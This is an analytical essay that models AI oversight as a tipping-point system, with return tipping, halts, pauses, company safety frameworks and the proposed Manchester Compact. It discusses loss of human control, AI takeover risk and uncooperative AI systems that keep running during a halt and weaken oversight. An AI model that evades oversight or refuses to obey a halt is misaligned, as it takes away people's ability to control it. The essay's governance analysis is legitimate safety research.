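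Since a brief crossing is harmless, preventing every crossing can take more effort than necessary. *Optimal Control of Nonautonomous Saddle Node Bifurcations* (Beekmann and Lux-Gottschalk, 2026) looks for the smallest intervention that stops an equation of this type from tipping, measured by the square of the effort at each moment. It proves that a temporary push has a single critical rate, below which the system tips and above which it recovers. The method then searches among interventions that put the system exactly on the border between tipping and recovery. This is sensible when the equation is known, but it leaves no room for error, so an agency that has only guessed the parameters would need to use more effort.

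### When turning back causes tipping

Reversing the forcing quickly shortens an overshoot, but in some systems the fast reversal itself causes tipping. Mathematicians call this *return tipping*. In the landscape picture, rising forcing moves the valley sideways, and the ball follows. The ball also follows the valley back if the forcing falls slowly, but if it falls too fast, the hilltop passes beneath the ball before the ball can keep up. The ball would have been safe if the forcing had stayed high.

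*Tipping Phenomena and Points of No Return in Ecosystems* sorts cases by comparing what happens when the forcing stays at its peak with what happens when it returns:

| | Forcing returns: safe | Forcing returns: tips |
|---|---|---|
| **Forcing stays at its peak: safe** | tracking | return tipping |
| **Forcing stays at its peak: tips** | point of return | point of no return |

Return tipping is a form of rate-induced tipping, so it requires basin instability in the direction of the reversal, meaning that the state the system has adapted to at high forcing must lie outside the basin of attraction at low forcing. In the paper's one-variable model of a fold, the direction in which the equilibrium shifts as the forcing rises determines whether the system can tip when the forcing rises too fast or when it falls too fast. With more variables, both can happen in the same system.

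The two dangers can make the effect of speed surprisingly complicated. Ritchie and colleagues, in their 2023 review, describe a small overshoot of a fold that rises and falls at the same rate:

- At a very slow rate, the system spends too long past the fold and tips.
- At a somewhat faster rate, it returns safely.
- Faster still, it turns back from the fold in time but tips because of the speed of change.
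- At a very fast rate, it is safe again, because the whole episode ends before the system can react.

So one overshoot can have three critical rates, and reversing as fast as possible does not reliably work. It did work in the review's model of a power grid, where a rapid rise in demand would otherwise have caused a blackout. A slow reversal failed to prevent the blackout, a faster one left a temporary drop in voltage, and the fastest caused no noticeable disruption.

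### Could a sudden halt to AI do this?

In the running example, a fall in AI capability can never cause tipping, because it only puts oversight further ahead. The danger of such a fall has to come from people's growing dependence on AI, which the example leaves out.

The same equation can describe the withdrawal of AI. Let $L$ be the essential work that people have to do without AI, $w$ the amount they can do, and $g = L - w$ the shortfall. Suppose people gain capacity at speed $s - g^2$, so they learn quickly when the work roughly matches their ability and lose capacity when it overwhelms them. Withdrawing AI raises $L$. With $s = 1$ and people starting at rest, a sudden permanent withdrawal of more than 2 units tips the system. A withdrawal of 3 units is safe if it is spread evenly over at least 1.4 units of time. If 3 units of AI work are lost suddenly, restoring them within about 0.29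 units of time still prevents the collapse.

A real halt could cause return tipping only if AI did more essential work than people could take over at short notice, and if falling behind made catching up harder. This could happen, for example, if the few people who could train others were busy with emergencies. Without such a mechanism, the halt might cause great hardship, but people would recover.

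Even then, a collapse of essential services is not yet a loss of control over AI. It could become one if officials hurriedly restarted AI with fewer safeguards, or if only some owners of AI systems obeyed a halt. In EleutherAI's model, cooperative AI does much of the monitoring, so switching it off while uncooperative systems kept running would weaken oversight when people needed it most.

None of this applies to a pause in *developing* AI, which leaves existing systems running. The US order against two Anthropic models in June 2026 did withdraw them from use, but it provides little evidence about dependence, because the models were new and people could go back to older ones.

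Preparation makes a halt less dangerous. In *The enrichment paradox*, the time people need to relearn a lost skill falls from 78 to 28 time units when they keep more of the basis for relearning it. Park, Kim and Han therefore recommend maintaining training programmes, documentation and apprenticeships. EleutherAI suggests developing AI with older, better-tested systems instead of the newest ones, and running essential services the same way would give a country something to fall back on.

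### Setting limits without knowing the threshold

Most of these responses require deciding when to act, but nobody knows the critical values. In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) argue that regulators should not wait until these are known, because by then it may be too late to intervene. They recommend acting on incomplete evidence, such as the interim results of tests for dangerous capabilities, and revising the rules as more evidence arrives.

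Kolt and colleagues mainly argue that when a risk spreads through connected systems, the harm from delay multiplies, whereas the losses from acting early usually only add up. They compare this with closing borders in a pandemic, which works best before anyone has complete information. For fast-spreading risks, they argue, a cost-benefit analysis can itself favour precaution. This is their reply to the common objection that precaution sacrifices the benefits of new technology without a proper analysis of that kind.

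I think this is right near a basin boundary. In the running example, the $s$ needed to stop a widening gap rises with the square of the gap. Far from the boundary, delay does much less harm, because a setback fades by itself. The argument also depends on early action being easy to undo. Extra safeguards added after a worrying test result usually are, but suddenly withdrawing AI that hospitals depend on might not be, and the resulting harm could multiply too.

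An early trigger also has to allow for slow reactions. If an institution takes seven months to notice a problem and act, and the length of tasks AI can do doubles every 3.6 months, that length nearly quadruples in the meantime. A limit based on task length would therefore have to trigger at about a quarter of the length that people consider dangerous.

### Current policies, route by route

**Company safety frameworks.** The leading AI companies' frameworks typically require stronger safeguards when a model reaches a named level of dangerous capability, for instance in cyberattacks. This mainly limits shocks, although it looks like a response to the threshold route. A model's skill at hacking indicates how much damage it could do, but not whether inspectors can still do their jobs. To address a threshold in oversight, a company would also have to tie its limits to the state of oversight, for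 example by holding back a new model if reviewers now take longer to correct known faults. Testing one model at a time also doesn't measure how quickly new models arrive, because a model gets the same result whether its predecessor came out five weeks or five years earlier.

**Early access for the US government.** According to Lawfare, the framework proposed in June 2026 would give the government voluntary access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. This helps against shocks if testers find serious faults in that time. It does little about speed, because delaying every release by 30 days doesn't change the growth rate. Overseers get a one-time head start of 30 days, and at the present pace the length of tasks AI can do grows by about a fifth in that time. The delay also doesn't protect against a model that its developer is already using internally.

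**The Manchester Compact.** Britain wants the G20 countries to agree this in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

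Stepping in and keeping AI from bad actors would limit shocks, while reporting and independent checks could speed up oversight. Faster oversight helps on every route. None of the compact's guardrails limits how capable AI becomes or how fast it improves, even though Prime Minister Andy Burnham justified the compact by warning of a "tipping point" at which AI improves itself without human direction. The first guardrail is more of a goal than a policy. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute sees no reliable proof that current safety methods will work for more powerful systems.

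Britain's domestic plans are aimed more clearly at shocks. A cybersecurity bill would tighten the rules for health, energy and water services and require them to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

Slowing AI development is a response to the rate route, and of the policies discussed here it acts most directly on $r$. *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower progress in AI capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis agreed. A slowdown would only postpone a loss caused by a capability threshold, unless people used the time to maintain their skills or improve oversight.

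Geo News' *Is it possible to slow down the development of AI?* (2026) names competition, geopolitics and the US government's reluctance as obstacles to slowing AI development. One expert cited in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks that agreeing on a slowdown could be harder than negotiating the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War.

US senator Bernie Sanders calls for an immediate pause in AI development in *Pause AI Development NOW* (2026). The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asks "Pause to do what?" and objects that a pause could make an AI takeover more likely, according to Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026).

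In the running example with $s = 1$, a rise of 3.14 units at a speed of 2 takes the agency to the point of no return. If AI progress stops halfway for one unit of time, the agency finishes the same rise with a gap of 0.13 and recovers. But if growth then continues indefinitely at a speed of 2, the agency reaches the point of no return at most 1.57 units of time after the pause ends, even if the pause was very long. To gain more time, people have to use the pause to raise $s$, or growth has to resume more slowly.

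A badly planned restart could make a pause harmful. Suppose AI had been growing at 0.5, a speed the agency could handle forever. During the pause, researchers keep having ideas and companies keep buying chips, so all the missed progress arrives at once when it ends. If the pause lasted longer than about 3.4 units of time, this jump would push the agency past its boundary. Real progress would probably not accumulate so completely, but a pause agreement should still limit how fast development may resume.
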